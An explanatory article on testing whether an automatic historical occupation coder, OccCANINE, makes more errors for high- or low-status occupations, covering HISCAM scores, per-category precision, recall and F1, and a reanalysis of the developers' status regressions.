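# Testing whether a classifier's errors follow socio-economic status

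## Automatic occupation coding and scores of social status

Automatic occupation coding uses software to turn written descriptions of people's work into standard numerical codes. Historians, economists and epidemiologists need these codes to compare occupations across countries or centuries, because clerks, priests and survey respondents describe the same job in many different ways. The Danish censuses of 1787 to 1901 contain 17,865 different descriptions of a farm servant, according to *Breaking the HISCO Barrier* (Dahl, Johansen and Vedel, 2024). At ten seconds a description, a person would need about 28 hours to code 10,000 of them, and large census files hold millions of records.

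Software codes occupations in minutes, but its mistakes may be spread unevenly across them. Because occupations differ in social standing, a tool that codes labourers well and lawyers badly, or the reverse, could distort studies of inequality and social mobility that rely on its output. Researchers can check for such a pattern with a stratified performance audit, in which they measure performance separately for each occupation and then test whether it rises or falls with a score of social standing.

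### From a census entry to a code

A classifier is a program that assigns an item one or more labels, or categories, from a fixed list. An occupation coder chooses from hundreds or thousands of labels, compared with two for a spam filter. For historical work the usual list is HISCO, the Historical International Standard Classification of Occupations, which three historians published in 2002. It modifies a scheme that statistical agencies adopted in 1968, so its codes connect past and present, according to *History of Work*, the HISCO page of the International Institute of Social History (IISG) in Amsterdam.

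HISCO groups occupations by the tasks they involve and gives each category a five-digit code. Zijdeman and Lambert (2010), in *Measuring social structure in the past*, explain the digits using the example of a railway service supervisor, code 22230. The first digit places the job among administrative and managerial workers, the first two among supervisors and foremen, and the first three among transport and communication supervisors. The last two digits identify the particular occupation. A wrong code can therefore differ from the correct one only in the final digits, or it can belong to another part of the economy. The number of categories varies with the edition, with Zijdeman and Lambert giving 1,881 and IISG 1,675. The digits do not rank occupations by social status, so relating errors to status requires a separate score.

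The entry "he fishes and farms" calls for two codes, 61110 for a general farmer and 64100 for a fisherman. With older, rule-based methods, a researcher corrected the spelling ("srvnt" became "servant"), removed filler words, looked up what remained in the HISCO catalogue, and repeated this work for each new archive. A machine-learning classifier learns from examples instead. Its developers gather a training set of descriptions that already have codes and adjust the program's internal numbers until its output matches those codes. They keep back other coded descriptions as a test set to measure its performance, because a program that had merely memorised its training examples would look perfect on them but might fail on everything else. Each category therefore has a training count, the number of its examples in the training set, and a test count, the number in the test set.

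Scoring the test set means comparing the classifier's output with the reference label, the code that the developers treat as correct. Usually a person assigned that label, and people disagree, so some of what an audit counts as error is a difference of opinion. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on present-day job descriptions in which agreement between expert coders was 42 to 71 per cent. These descriptions often run to two to four words and have no single right answer. The same problem arises in HISCO, which has one code for policemen and detectives and another for policemen and other maintainers of law and order. A bare "constable" could plausibly go to either.

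### OccCANINE and its average

OccCANINE is an open-source HISCO coder from the University of Southern Denmark. Dahl and colleagues first described it in an April 2024 working paper, after training it on 14 million pairs of descriptions and codes from 22 sources. They trained the latest version on 15.8 million pairs from 29 sources in 13 languages. The sources include Danish, British and Canadian censuses, English marriage certificates and Swedish population registers.

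The program has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, adapted from the language model CANINE, converts the text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It processes text letter by letter rather than in words or word pieces, so a slip such as "frmter" for "farmer" does less damage. The decoder then converts the numbers into codes. Users can choose a decoder that computes a probability for each of 1,919 possible codes and keeps those above a threshold, or one that writes out codes one digit at a time. Both return 61110 and 64100 for "he fishes and tends to his farm".

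Dahl and colleagues split 18.5 million coded records at random within each source. They used 85 per cent for training, two portions of 5 per cent each for checks during development, and the last 5 per cent for the final test. The digit-by-digit decoder was 96.1 per cent accurate on the 931,474 test records, with partial credit when it found only some of an entry's codes. That is far above the 46 to 79 per cent that Langezaal and colleagues list for other occupation coders, although those tools use different classifications and data.

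The figure is high partly because common strings such as "farmer" recur in old records and so appear in both the training set and the test set. When the team kept only strings that never occur in training, performance fell to around 80 per cent. It also fell on archives that contributed nothing to the training data. Across six such sources, the program's five-digit codes agreed with the existing ones in 64 to 90 per cent of cases. Agreement was highest for Swedish strike records and lowest for a German denazification survey and British bankruptcy records. These tests show that a headline figure depends a good deal on which records go into it, but they are not a reason to distrust the tool for ordinary use, since real archives also contain many familiar strings.

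Overall accuracy counts every test record once, so common occupations affect it most. The test set would hold about 485 records per code if they were spread evenly, but some occupations are far more common than others. Among the Dutch grooms whom Zijdeman and Lambert studied, three codes dominate agriculture, fishing and forestry. Suppose that a rare occupation has 50 test records and the classifier gets every one wrong. Overall accuracy drops by about five thousandths of a percentage point, too little to notice in a reported figure of 96.1 per cent. The remaining 3.9 per cent amounts to some 36,000 records, enough in principle for the classifier to fail completely in 700 occupations of that size. Dahl and colleagues found that OccCANINE's average accuracy was still close to 90 per cent among the rarest codes, so it does not fail on that scale. But they had to count by category to find this,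 and an average over the rare codes can also hide weak ones.

### How HISCAM ranks occupations

To test whether the categories a classifier codes poorly have high or low social status, a researcher needs a status score for each category. For HISCO codes, this is usually the HISCAM score. HISCAM derives from CAMSIS, a sociology project that infers social rank from who people associate with. The method assumes that people marry, befriend and raise one another mostly within their own social level, so the more often two occupations occur in the same families, the closer they probably are in status.

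In *The construction of HISCAM*, Lambert, Zijdeman and colleagues (2013) applied the method to over two million links between the occupations of parents and children. The links come mainly from marriage registers, which often list a groom's occupation alongside those of his father and father-in-law. The links cover Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden from 1800 to 1938.

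The first step is a large table of counts, with the younger generation's occupations down the side, the older generation's along the top, and in each cell the number of families that combine the two. The second step is to find scores that reproduce the table. The statistical model for this, which Leo Goodman published in 1979, can be written as

log Fᵢⱼ = a + rᵢ + cⱼ + φuᵢvⱼ

Here Fᵢⱼ is the expected number of families that combine occupation i with occupation j. The terms a, rᵢ and cⱼ account for the size of the table and how common each occupation is. With only these terms, a lawyer's son would be no more likely than anyone else to become a lawyer. The last term adds the social structure, where uᵢ and vⱼ are the scores of the two occupations, measured from an average of zero, and φ is how strongly the scores are related to the pairings. Two scores with the same sign have a positive product,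 which raises the expected count, while scores with opposite signs lower it. A computer searches for the scores that bring the expected counts closest to the real ones.

*HIS-CAM* (2008), a conference presentation by Lambert, Zijdeman and colleagues, shows how the scoring works with a small table of husbands' and wives' jobs. In 28 couples, one spouse has the first job on the list and the other has the second. In 80 couples, both spouses have the last job, and only three couples combine it with either of the first two. The first two jobs therefore get scores between 70 and 75, and the last gets a score of about 10. The calculation uses no information about pay, schooling or skill.

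*Three new occupational status indices for England and Wales, 1800–1939* (Clark, Cummins and Curtis, 2024) describes how the HISCAM team handled rare occupations and farm jobs. Rare occupations give unstable scores, so the team merged any with fewer than 30 observations into similar ones. Farmers and farm workers appear in the same families because they live and work on the same land, despite their difference in rank, and the model would wrongly count this as social closeness. The team therefore left agriculture out of the estimation and gave farm jobs the average score of the occupations that farm families combined with farming. Both adjustments matter when auditing a classifier, because errors concentrate in rare categories and farm jobs are common in historical records.

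The final scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 in the population that the team analysed. Scores below 1 or above 99 are set to those limits. *Beyond the Parental Generation* (Knigge, 2016) reports scores of 10.6 for servants, 32.5 for unspecified workers, 50.7 for farmers and 99 for judges in Dutch marriage records. One point is therefore a very small step on the scale, which matters when interpreting results given "per point".

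A score describes the people in an occupation rather than the work they do. CAMSIS's *HISCAM* (2013), the download page for the scores, discusses the surprisingly high score of 65 for blast-furnacemen. One explanation is that the nineteenth-century average included so many poor farm labourers that an industrial worker stood above it. The other is sampling error, which is largest for occupations with few recorded families. Some scales cover single countries, while universal scales pool them all. CAMSIS recommends the universal scale where national samples are small, as in Germany and Sweden. But the Netherlands and Quebec supply about 84 per cent of the 1.3 million pairs in the universal male scale, according to the counts that Clark and colleagues list.

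Scholars also disagree about what the scale measures. Its creators say it measures a position in the structure of stratification, and they avoid "status" and "class", which have several meanings. Most users treat it as a measure of socio-economic status, and Clark and colleagues tested whether this is justified. From English records they built one index by the HISCAM method, using 1.6 million marriages, and another from literacy, schooling and wealth at death, without using family ties. The two indices correlated at 0.86, which is good evidence, at least for England, that family ties reflect socio-economic rank. Clark and colleagues also warn that the British HISCAM scale is based on only 51,419 pairs, so its scores for many less common occupations have considerable error.

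Prestige scales such as SIOPS, the Standard International Occupational Prestige Scale, average survey respondents' rankings of occupations by social standing. ISEI, the International Socio-Economic Index, combines the typical education and income of people in an occupation. *Occupational earning potential* (Oesch, Lipps and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer scale based on earnings alone. On this scale, an occupation whose median full-time pay equals the national median scores 50.

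These scales mostly agree, as Oesch and colleagues point out, so the choice between them will seldom reverse a finding. Farming is the exception. Zijdeman and Lambert found a correlation of 0.66 between HISCAM and SIOPS among Dutch grooms. The correlation rose to 0.76 when they excluded a single code, field crop farmers, who rank much higher in prestige than on HISCAM. Because these correlations count every groom, farmers affect them much more than they would affect a regression that counts each occupation once.

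### Reading a status slope

Once every category has a performance figure and a HISCAM score, a researcher can use linear regression to fit a straight line relating performance to HISCAM score. The slope of this line, called the status slope here, is the change in performance for each additional point of the score. The classifier does worse on high-status occupations if the slope is negative and on low-status occupations if it is positive.

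Suppose five occupations have status scores of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and a classifier correctly codes 95, 93, 94, 90 and 91 per cent of their records, respectively. On the best-fitting line, accuracy falls by 0.11 percentage points per point of status, or 4.4 percentage points over the 40 points between the lowest and highest scores.

With only five occupations, a different five might have given a different line. The standard error estimates how far the slope would typically stray from its true value from one sample to the next. In the example it is 0.04, a bit more than a third of the slope. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero, in either direction, if status and accuracy had no relationship. It is not the probability that there is no relationship. Here the p-value is about 8 per cent. By convention, researchers call a result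 statistically significant when the p-value is below 5 per cent, though economists often flag results below 10 per cent as well.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of slopes compatible with the data. If intervals were computed this way for many samples, 95% of them would contain the true slope. The interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate when there are hundreds of categories, but about 3.2 when there are only five. In the example, it runs from −0.24 to +0.02. Because this range includes zero, the slope is not significant at the 5% level. But the range also includes −0.24, a slope that would put the highest-status occupation almost ten percentage points below the lowest, so the data are compatible with a serious status pattern as well as with none.

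The example has far fewer categories than a real audit, and it leaves out the possibility that a slope appears even though status itself has nothing to do with the errors. Dahl and colleagues suspected that high-status occupations are rarer in the records, which would give a classifier fewer examples of them to learn from. Vague job titles or unreliable reference labels could also produce a slope if they were more common at one end of the social scale. An audit of a classifier such as OccCANINE therefore has to find out whether it does worse on occupations of high or low status and, if so, why.

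## Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 for a single category

To relate performance to status, a researcher first needs a performance figure for each category. The usual choices are accuracy, precision, recall and F1. These measures can rank the same two categories in opposite orders, so the choice of measure can determine whether performance appears to rise or fall with status.

### Four counts and four formulas

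Take the category of judges. Every test record falls into one of four groups:

- True positives (TP) are judges whom the classifier codes as judges.
- False negatives (FN) are judges who get some other code.
- False positives (FP) are people in other occupations whom the classifier codes as judges.
- True negatives (TN) are all the remaining records.

This is a one-against-the-rest comparison, because it treats the hundreds of other occupations as a single group of non-judges. The four measures are

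recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Recall is the share of real judges whom the classifier finds, and precision is the share of people it labels as judges who really are judges. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. With a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.1, F1 is only 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55. Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that F1 depends on the total number of errors and not on their type, so ten missed judges lower it exactly as much as ten people wrongly labelled as judges.

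Each wrong code counts against two categories. A judge coded as a lawyer is a false negative for judges and a false positive for lawyers.

### A rare and a common category with the same error rates

Suppose that a test set of 100,000 records contains 100 judges and 10,000 servants. For each category, the classifier finds 90 per cent of the members and wrongly includes 0.1 per cent of the non-members. The second figure is the false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN).

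| | Judges | Servants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 9,000 |
| False negatives | 10 | 1,000 |
| False positives | 100 | 90 |
| True negatives | 99,800 | 89,910 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 99.89% | 98.91% |

The two categories have almost the same number of false positives, since 0.1 per cent of 99,900 people is about 100 and 0.1 per cent of 90,000 is 90. These errors make up more than half of all the people coded as judges but only about 1 per cent of those coded as servants, because there are 90 correct codes for judges and 9,000 for servants.

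Accuracy is higher for judges than for servants because there are so few judges. Out of 100,000 records in each case, the classifier makes 110 errors involving judges and 1,090 involving servants. A program that never used the code for judges would make only 100 errors involving them. Its accuracy would be 99.90 per cent, slightly higher than the classifier's figure in the table, but its recall would be zero.

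Judges have a HISCAM score of 99 and servants have 10.6. When each metric is plotted against these scores, the line through the two categories is flat for recall and slopes upwards for accuracy. It slopes downwards for F1, by 0.36 percentage points per point of status, and more steeply downwards for precision. An auditor could therefore use the same predictions to report a bias against high-status occupations, a bias in their favour or no bias, depending on the metric.

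### Where the difference comes from

A category's prevalence is its share of the test records, 0.1 per cent for the judges and 10 per cent for the servants. Write π for prevalence, R for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + f(1 − π))

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) derive this formula from Bayes' theorem in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*. The term Rπ is the share of all records that are judges correctly coded as judges, and f(1 − π) is the share that are other people coded as judges. As a category becomes rarer, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second approaches f. They plot how precision changes for a hypothetical classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Its precision is 0.99 when one record in ten belongs to the category, 0.38 when one in a thousand does, and 0.06 when one in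 ten thousand does.

F1 inherits the problem because precision is one of its two ingredients. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives a general formula for F1 at any prevalence, which in the notation used here becomes

F1 = 2Rπ / (π(1 + R) + f(1 − π))

If recall R and the false positive rate f are fixed, F1 also falls as prevalence π falls. Prevalence can even change which of two classifiers has the higher F1, as Brabec and colleagues show with an example.

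For accuracy the formula is

accuracy = 1 − π(1 − R) − f(1 − π)

The classifier misses a share 1 − R of the category's members, which is 10 per cent in the example, and wrongly adds a share f of non-members, which is 0.1 per cent. A larger category means more records with the high error rate and fewer with the low one. Accuracy therefore falls as prevalence rises whenever 1 − R is greater than f, which is nearly always the case when the classifier has hundreds of categories to choose from.

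Recall does not depend directly on how common a category is, because it uses only the category's own members. If an archive held twice as many judges, described in the same words, the classifier would find twice as many and miss twice as many, so recall would stay the same. Recall can still differ between archives that describe judges differently. It also tends to be lower in categories with few training examples, but that is a weakness of the classifier and would appear in any sensible measure. Precision falls in rarer categories partly because of arithmetic, and that part of the fall would occur even if the classifier had learned every category equally well.

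A category's precision also depends on how common the other categories are. In Opitz's two-category example, a classifier correctly labels 15 of the 25 members of x and mistakes five of the 15 members of y for x. Precision for x is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. If y doubles in size while x and the classifier's error rates stay the same, the classifier mistakes ten members of y for x, and precision for x drops to 0.60. Similarly, if a classifier mistakes some lawyers for judges, its precision for the code for judges could be lower in a town with many lawyers.

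A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent is far too high for a typical HISCO code. If OccCANINE's roughly 36,000 test errors were spread evenly over 1,919 codes, each code would have about 19 false positives, a rate of 0.002 per cent. At that rate, a code with 50 test records and a recall of 0.90 would still have a precision of only 0.70, compared with more than 0.99 for a code with 5,000 records. Real errors cluster in codes that resemble one another, so these figures are only a rough guide to the possible size of the effect.

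### Comparing categories of different sizes

Low precision in a rare category is a problem for anyone who uses the codes. A historian who extracts everyone coded as a judge in the example gets 190 people, 100 of whom are not judges. But low precision is poor evidence that the classifier handles judges' records worse than servants' records, which is what a test for bias is usually meant to detect.

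In *meval*, a statistical toolbox for auditing medical image classifiers, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against comparing F1 between groups with different prevalence. In one of their case studies, the accuracy of a classifier that detects malignant skin lesions differed significantly between subgroups of patients and images, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some subgroups. The subgroups did not differ significantly in the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which does not depend on prevalence. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a category than to a randomly chosen non-member.

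One drawback of AUROC is that it can be similar across groups even when their error rates differ, as the second case study shows. Sutariya and Petersen trained a classifier on chest X-rays and examined its "no finding" label, which marks a patient as free of disease. Among patients who did have a finding, the share wrongly given this label differed significantly between racial groups, while AUROC did not. The classifier ranked patients about equally well in each group, but the single cut-off that turned its scores into labels wrongly cleared a larger share of these patients in some groups than in others. Historians who use an occupation coder receive its labels and seldom look at the scores, so an audit that relied on AUROC alone could miss errors that affect their work.

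Another option is to adjust precision for prevalence. Sutariya and Petersen include a rescaled version called precision gain:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

Precision gain is zero when precision is no better than assigning the label at random, and one when precision is perfect. Substituting the earlier formula for precision reduces it to 1 − f/R, which does not depend on prevalence. The judges and the servants both score 0.999. However, scores crowd together near one. If the precision for judges were only 0.05, precision gain would still be 0.98, so a regression on this scale could make a serious problem look trivial.

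Opitz suggests recalculating precision as though every category were equally common, while Brabec and colleagues recommend calculating it for whatever prevalence matters in practice. For a status audit, Opitz's version removes the advantage that common occupations have. But it describes a hypothetical archive with as many judges as servants, so it is better for comparing categories than for predicting how many errors a historian will find.

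### Micro and macro averages

A developer can combine the categories into one figure in two ways. A micro average adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of every category, then applies the formula once. A macro average applies the formula to each category and averages the results, so categories such as judges and servants have equal weight regardless of their size.

When every record has one true code and receives one predicted code, each wrong code adds one false positive and one false negative to the totals. Micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 therefore all equal overall accuracy, the share of records given the right code. The one-against-the-rest accuracy in the table is a different measure, although it is also called accuracy. Some researchers also use "accuracy" to mean a category's recall, the share of records truly in that category that were given the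 right code.

Macro recall is the chance of a correct code when someone picks a category at random and then picks one of its records at random. Opitz shows that macro recall does not change with prevalence, whereas macro precision and macro F1 do. Macro F1 is defined either as the mean of the categories' F1 scores or as the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. For the judges and servants, these definitions give 0.78 and 0.81 respectively, but the gap can reach 0.5 in extreme cases.

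A regression with one data point per category resembles a macro average, since it gives a tiny occupation the same weight as a huge one. Precision and F1 still depend on prevalence, and equal weighting increases the influence of the rare categories, where the resulting distortion is greatest.

### How OccCANINE's developers score a record

Because an entry can have several codes, OccCANINE's developers score each record by comparing two sets of codes, and then average the scores over all records. If a record has t reference codes and p predicted codes, and k codes appear in both sets, the definitions in the latest version of their work reduce to

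precision = k / p

recall = k / t

F1 = 2k / (p + t)

accuracy = k / (the larger of p and t)

Accuracy therefore always equals the lower of precision and recall. Because it excludes true negatives, it avoids the inflated figures that one-against-the-rest accuracy gives for rare categories.

If the program returns only the farmer's code for "he fishes and farms", precision is 1, recall and accuracy are 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. If an entry has one reference code and the program returns that code plus an extra one, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, while accuracy and F1 are unchanged. When there is one reference code and one predicted code, all four scores are 1 if the codes match and 0 if they don't.

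The measures can therefore differ only through records where the program predicts the wrong number of codes. For the digit-by-digit decoder, Dahl and colleagues report the same accuracy and precision on the test data, about 0.96, with an F1 of 0.963 and recall of 0.967. Recall is slightly higher because the program adds superfluous codes more often than it leaves out correct ones. For English records all four figures are 0.944, while for Swedish records precision is 0.941 and recall 0.973.

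A nearly correct code counts as wrong in these scores, but the developers also calculate them on shortened codes. Accuracy is 97.7 per cent when only the first digit has to match. More than half of the errors therefore put a person in the wrong major group of occupations, and the rest have the right first digit but a wrong later one.

### What happens when the scores are grouped by occupation

For the status audit, the developers needed a figure for each HISCO code instead of each record. In slides from November 2025, Dahl and colleagues describe this figure only as the error rate for that code. The natural way to calculate it is to average the scores of all test records that share a reference label, such as judge. This is an inference about their method, but it has a consequence that can be checked against their results.

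If every record has one reference code and one predicted code, a judge's record scores 1 on all four measures when the program codes it correctly and 0 on all four when it does not. The average over judges is therefore the share of judges coded correctly, which is recall, whatever the column is called. A lawyer miscoded as a judge lowers the average for lawyers but does not change the average for judges. In the worked example, the judges would score 0.90 on "precision" as well as on recall, and the 100 people wrongly coded as judges would not affect either score.

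The equality holds slightly less exactly when records have several codes. The test data contain more of these records than the archives do, because the developers created extra ones by joining two descriptions with a word such as "and". If a record counts towards each of its reference codes, missing the code for fisherman in "he fishes and farms" also lowers the recall for farmers.

The published results fit this account closely. In the later audit, the status slope is −0.0005 for accuracy, precision, recall and F1, each with a standard error of 0.0003. When the developers also include the training count, all four slopes become −0.0004. Textbook precision and recall depend on different errors, so if these were the measures used, such close agreement across 1,055 occupations would be a strange coincidence.

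The slopes varied more in the 2024 audit, from −0.0010 for accuracy to almost zero for recall. At that time OccCANINE chose codes by a probability threshold, which can easily produce too many codes or none, and accuracy counted only exact matches. A record given one correct code and one extra code scored 0 on accuracy, 0.5 on precision and 1 on recall, so grouping by true code would not have made the columns equal.

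If the inference is right, the later audit's four columns all report roughly the same test, a test of recall, so their agreement adds no support to the finding. The audit also wouldn't show whether false positives are concentrated in high-status or low-status occupations. The developers could find out by averaging the same record scores over all records that received a given code. For records with single codes, that average is ordinary precision.

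### Choosing a measure for a question about bias

Recall is the right measure for testing whether the classifier works equally well for people in high-status and low-status occupations, because it is the share of people truly in an occupation who receive the correct code. It suits studies that start from known groups, such as a comparison of how often the sons of labourers and the sons of lawyers receive a wrong code.

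Precision matters when a study starts from the assigned codes, for instance by selecting everyone coded as a judge and examining their wealth. If precision rises or falls with status, such samples contain a larger share of wrongly coded people at one end of the social scale. This may be important to know even if the only cause is that the occupations at that end are rarer.

Studies that count occupations need both precision and recall. The number of people who receive a code, divided by the number who should have it, equals recall divided by precision. In the example this ratio is 1.9 for judges and 0.91 for servants, so a historian would count almost twice as many judges as there were and about 9% too few servants. Recall alone would not show this difference, because it is 0.90 for both occupations.

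F1 is convenient for choosing between two classifiers on the same test data, where prevalence is the same for both. It is less useful for comparing occupations, because a slope in F1 could come from missed members, false positives or differences in prevalence. One-against-the-rest accuracy is the least informative of the four measures when there are hundreds of categories, because true negatives make up almost all of it.

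If an audit reports recall, precision and the test count for each category, readers can work out the false-positive rate. They can then recalculate precision for an archive with a different mix of occupations, provided the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes there.

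## Regressing performance on status

Dahl and colleagues tested twice whether OccCANINE's performance varies with social status. In 2024 they found no significant relationship. In the later version they found a weak negative one, with slightly lower performance for high-status occupations. The estimated slope for accuracy was steeper in 2024, so the change in findings does not mean that the tool became more biased.

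### From a plot to two equations

The analysis starts from a table with one row per HISCO code, listing the classifier's average performance on that code, the code's HISCAM score and its training count.

The next step is a plot with status along the bottom, performance up the side and one dot per code. Dahl and colleagues drew a trend curve through the dots with a generalized additive model, which does not assume any particular shape. The model fits a smooth curve and balances closeness to the dots against a penalty for bends, so the curve bends only where the data give it good reason to. This guards against patterns that a straight line would miss. If a classifier did badly on both the lowest and the highest occupations and well on those in between, the best straight line could be flat. In both audits the curve was close to a straight line, so the developers went on to linear regression:

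performanceₕ = α + β × statusₕ + εₕ

Here h is a HISCO code, β is the status slope and α is the height of the line at a status of zero. The residual εₕ is how far code h lies above or below the line. The fitted α and β minimize the sum of the squared residuals.

In their slides from November 2025, Dahl and colleagues mistakenly label the left-hand side of this equation as an error rate. Their results table reports measures of performance, and they interpret a negative slope as a fall in performance. If the left-hand side were an error rate, a negative slope would mean fewer errors in high-status occupations, the opposite of the published interpretation.

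The second equation adds the training count, nₕ:

performanceₕ = α + β × statusₕ + γ × log(nₕ) + εₕ

Now β compares occupations that differ in status but have the same training count. The regression uses the logarithm of the count because counts range from a handful to hundreds of thousands, and ten extra examples help a code with ten far more than a code with 100,000. On a log scale, every doubling is an equal step. Whether an auditor should hold the training count fixed depends on its causal role, which the developers call contestable.

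### The 2024 audit

Dahl and colleagues published their first audit, which covers 1,005 codes, in February 2024 and kept it in the April revision. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status slope | −0.0010 [−0.0025; 0.0005] | −0.0003 [−0.0012; 0.0005] | −0.0003 [−0.0012; 0.0005] | −0.00004 [−0.0007; 0.0007] |
| Status slope, with training count included | 0.0008 [−0.0005; 0.0021] | 0.0005 [−0.0004; 0.0013] | 0.0003 [−0.0006; 0.0011] | 0.0005 [−0.0001; 0.0012] |
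| Log of training count | 0.0752 [0.0678; 0.0826] | 0.0328 [0.0282; 0.0374] | 0.0244 [0.0195; 0.0294] | 0.0230 [0.0187; 0.0272] |

All eight intervals for the status slope include zero, but the training count is strongly related to every measure. If the logarithm is natural, as is standard in statistical software, a code with ten times as many training examples as another has accuracy about 17 percentage points higher and recall about 5 points higher.

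The status slope changes from negative to positive in all four columns once the training count enters the equation. An identity that holds for any linear regression explains the size of the change:

slope without the count = slope with the count + γ × δ

In this formula δ is the slope from a regression of the log training count on status. The developers do not report δ, but it can be calculated from the table. For accuracy it is (−0.0010 − 0.0008) / 0.0752, or −0.024, and the other columns give values between −0.023 and −0.025. Each extra point of HISCAM therefore goes with about 2.4 per cent fewer training examples. The predicted training count for judges is about an eighth of that for servants. As the developers suspected, high-status occupations are rarer in their data.

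### The later audit

Dahl and colleagues showed the later results in slides dated 20 November 2025, which label them as new and not yet in the working paper. The economics catalogue EconPapers had listed the revised paper by 26 February 2026 and dates it to that year. The new audit covers 1,055 codes. This time the brackets contain standard errors.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
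| Status slope | −0.0005* (0.0003) | −0.0005* (0.0003) | −0.0005* (0.0003) | −0.0005* (0.0003) |
| Status slope, with training count included | −0.0004 (0.0003) | −0.0004 (0.0003) | −0.0004 (0.0003) | −0.0004 (0.0003) |
| Log of training count | 0.0045** (0.0018) | 0.0046** (0.0018) | 0.0044** (0.0018) | 0.0049*** (0.0018) |

One star means a p-value below 10 per cent, two stars below 5 per cent and three stars below 1 per cent. The status slope has one star, so it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. All four columns probably measure recall, so they count as one borderline result.

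The coefficient on the training count is much smaller than in 2024. Having ten times as many training examples is now associated with only about one percentage point higher accuracy, down from 17 points.

### The slopes in percentage points

Performance runs from 0 to 1 in these regressions, so a slope of −0.0005 means it falls by 0.05 percentage points for each additional point of HISCAM. The fall is 0.75 percentage points over one standard deviation of HISCAM (15 points) and 0.9 over the 18 points between unspecified workers and farmers.

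The next table gives the predicted difference in performance between judges and servants, two occupations near opposite ends of the scale. A negative figure means the classifier does worse on judges. The intervals for the later audit come from its rounded standard errors, so they are approximate.

| | Difference, judges minus servants | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, accuracy | −8.8 points | −22.1 to +4.4 |
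| 2024, accuracy, with training count | +7.1 points | −4.4 to +18.6 |
| 2024, recall | −0.3 points | −6.2 to +6.2 |
| Later audit, all measures | −4.4 points | −9.6 to +0.8 |
| Later audit, all measures, with training count | −3.5 points | −8.7 to +1.7 |

A difference of 4.4 points is large relative to the error rate, though small relative to an accuracy of 96 per cent. If the classifier miscoded 5 per cent of servants, the regression line would predict that it miscodes 9.4 per cent of judges, almost twice the rate. Most comparisons in historical research involve occupations much closer in status, for which the predicted difference is below one or two points.

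### How the developers' verdict changed

In 2024 Dahl and colleagues concluded that status and performance had no statistically significant or "practically meaningful correlation". The November 2025 slides include the new table in an appendix, but the main slide on bias still describes error rates as uncorrelated with status. In the revised paper, the developers report a small negative effect and describe performance as weakly correlated with status. They also advise users to watch for systematic errors, but still say the two regressions show practically no correlation.

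The later wording fits the evidence better than the 2024 wording. The 2024 audit's interval for accuracy was wide enough to include a gap of 22 percentage points between judges and servants, which most historians would consider meaningful. Its accuracy slope was twice as steep as the later audit's, but it was not significant because its standard error (about 0.0008, as implied by the interval) was more than twice as large.

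The developers also use the later table to test their suspicion that rarity causes the pattern, and they note that the slope is no longer significant once the regression includes the training count. This is weak support, because the slope only moves from −0.0005 to −0.0004, with the same standard error, and that small change is enough to lose significance at the 10 per cent level.

The identity from the 2024 audit gives a better estimate of how much rarity can explain. If status and training count are related as they were then, with δ at about −0.024, rarity contributes 0.0045 × −0.024, or about −0.0001 per point of status, which is roughly a fifth of the later slope. The other four-fifths might be due to something else about high-status occupations, or to chance. By the same calculation, rarity contributed −0.0018 per point to the accuracy slope in 2024, more than the whole of it, which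 is why that slope changed sign.

### What else changed between the audits

The halving of the accuracy slope does not show that the developers improved the classifier. The slopes for F1 and precision became steeper, from −0.0003 to −0.0005, and the recall slope went from almost zero to −0.0005. If we treat the two audits as independent samples, none of these four changes is larger than about one standard error of the difference, so chance alone could have produced them.

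The training-count coefficient fell by far too much for chance to explain, but several things changed between the 2024 table and the later one. The digit-by-digit decoder replaced the threshold method of choosing codes, and the training data grew by about an eighth.

The developers also made the later training harder. They altered letters and words in occupational descriptions, or translated the descriptions into another language and back, and kept the variants that changed an earlier model's output. They also added machine-translated descriptions, and random strings of letters labelled "no occupation" to make the model less likely to assign codes to nonsense.

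In 2024 Dahl and colleagues also measured performance differently, using about a million validation records instead of the final test set and an accuracy measure that gave no partial credit. The new accuracy measure could explain some of the drop in the accuracy column, where the training-count coefficient fell by a factor of 17. It is less likely to explain the drops in the F1, precision and recall columns, where the coefficient fell by a factor of five to seven.

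The threshold is one plausible reason. A classifier tends to give rare codes low probabilities, and the output omits any code whose probability is below the threshold. The developers noted in 2024 that users could find more members of rare occupations by lowering the threshold, but would also get more false positives. The digit-by-digit decoder has no threshold. However, the developers state that the later model's threshold decoder gives equivalent results in the status regressions, which suggests that the decoder is not the whole explanation.

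Scoring the old and new models on the same records, with the same definitions and the same list of codes, would separate the effect of the model from that of the measurement. This would require records that neither model had trained on.

### A straight line for an outcome between 0 and 1

A sloping straight line will eventually predict performance above 1, which is impossible. Statisticians often avoid this with a logistic curve, which flattens out as it approaches 0 or 1. The logistic curve also treats a change near those limits as larger than the same change in the middle of the range. A straight line treats a fall in accuracy from 99 to 98 per cent as equal to a fall from 80 to 79 per cent, although the first doubles the number of errors and the second increases it by only a twentieth.

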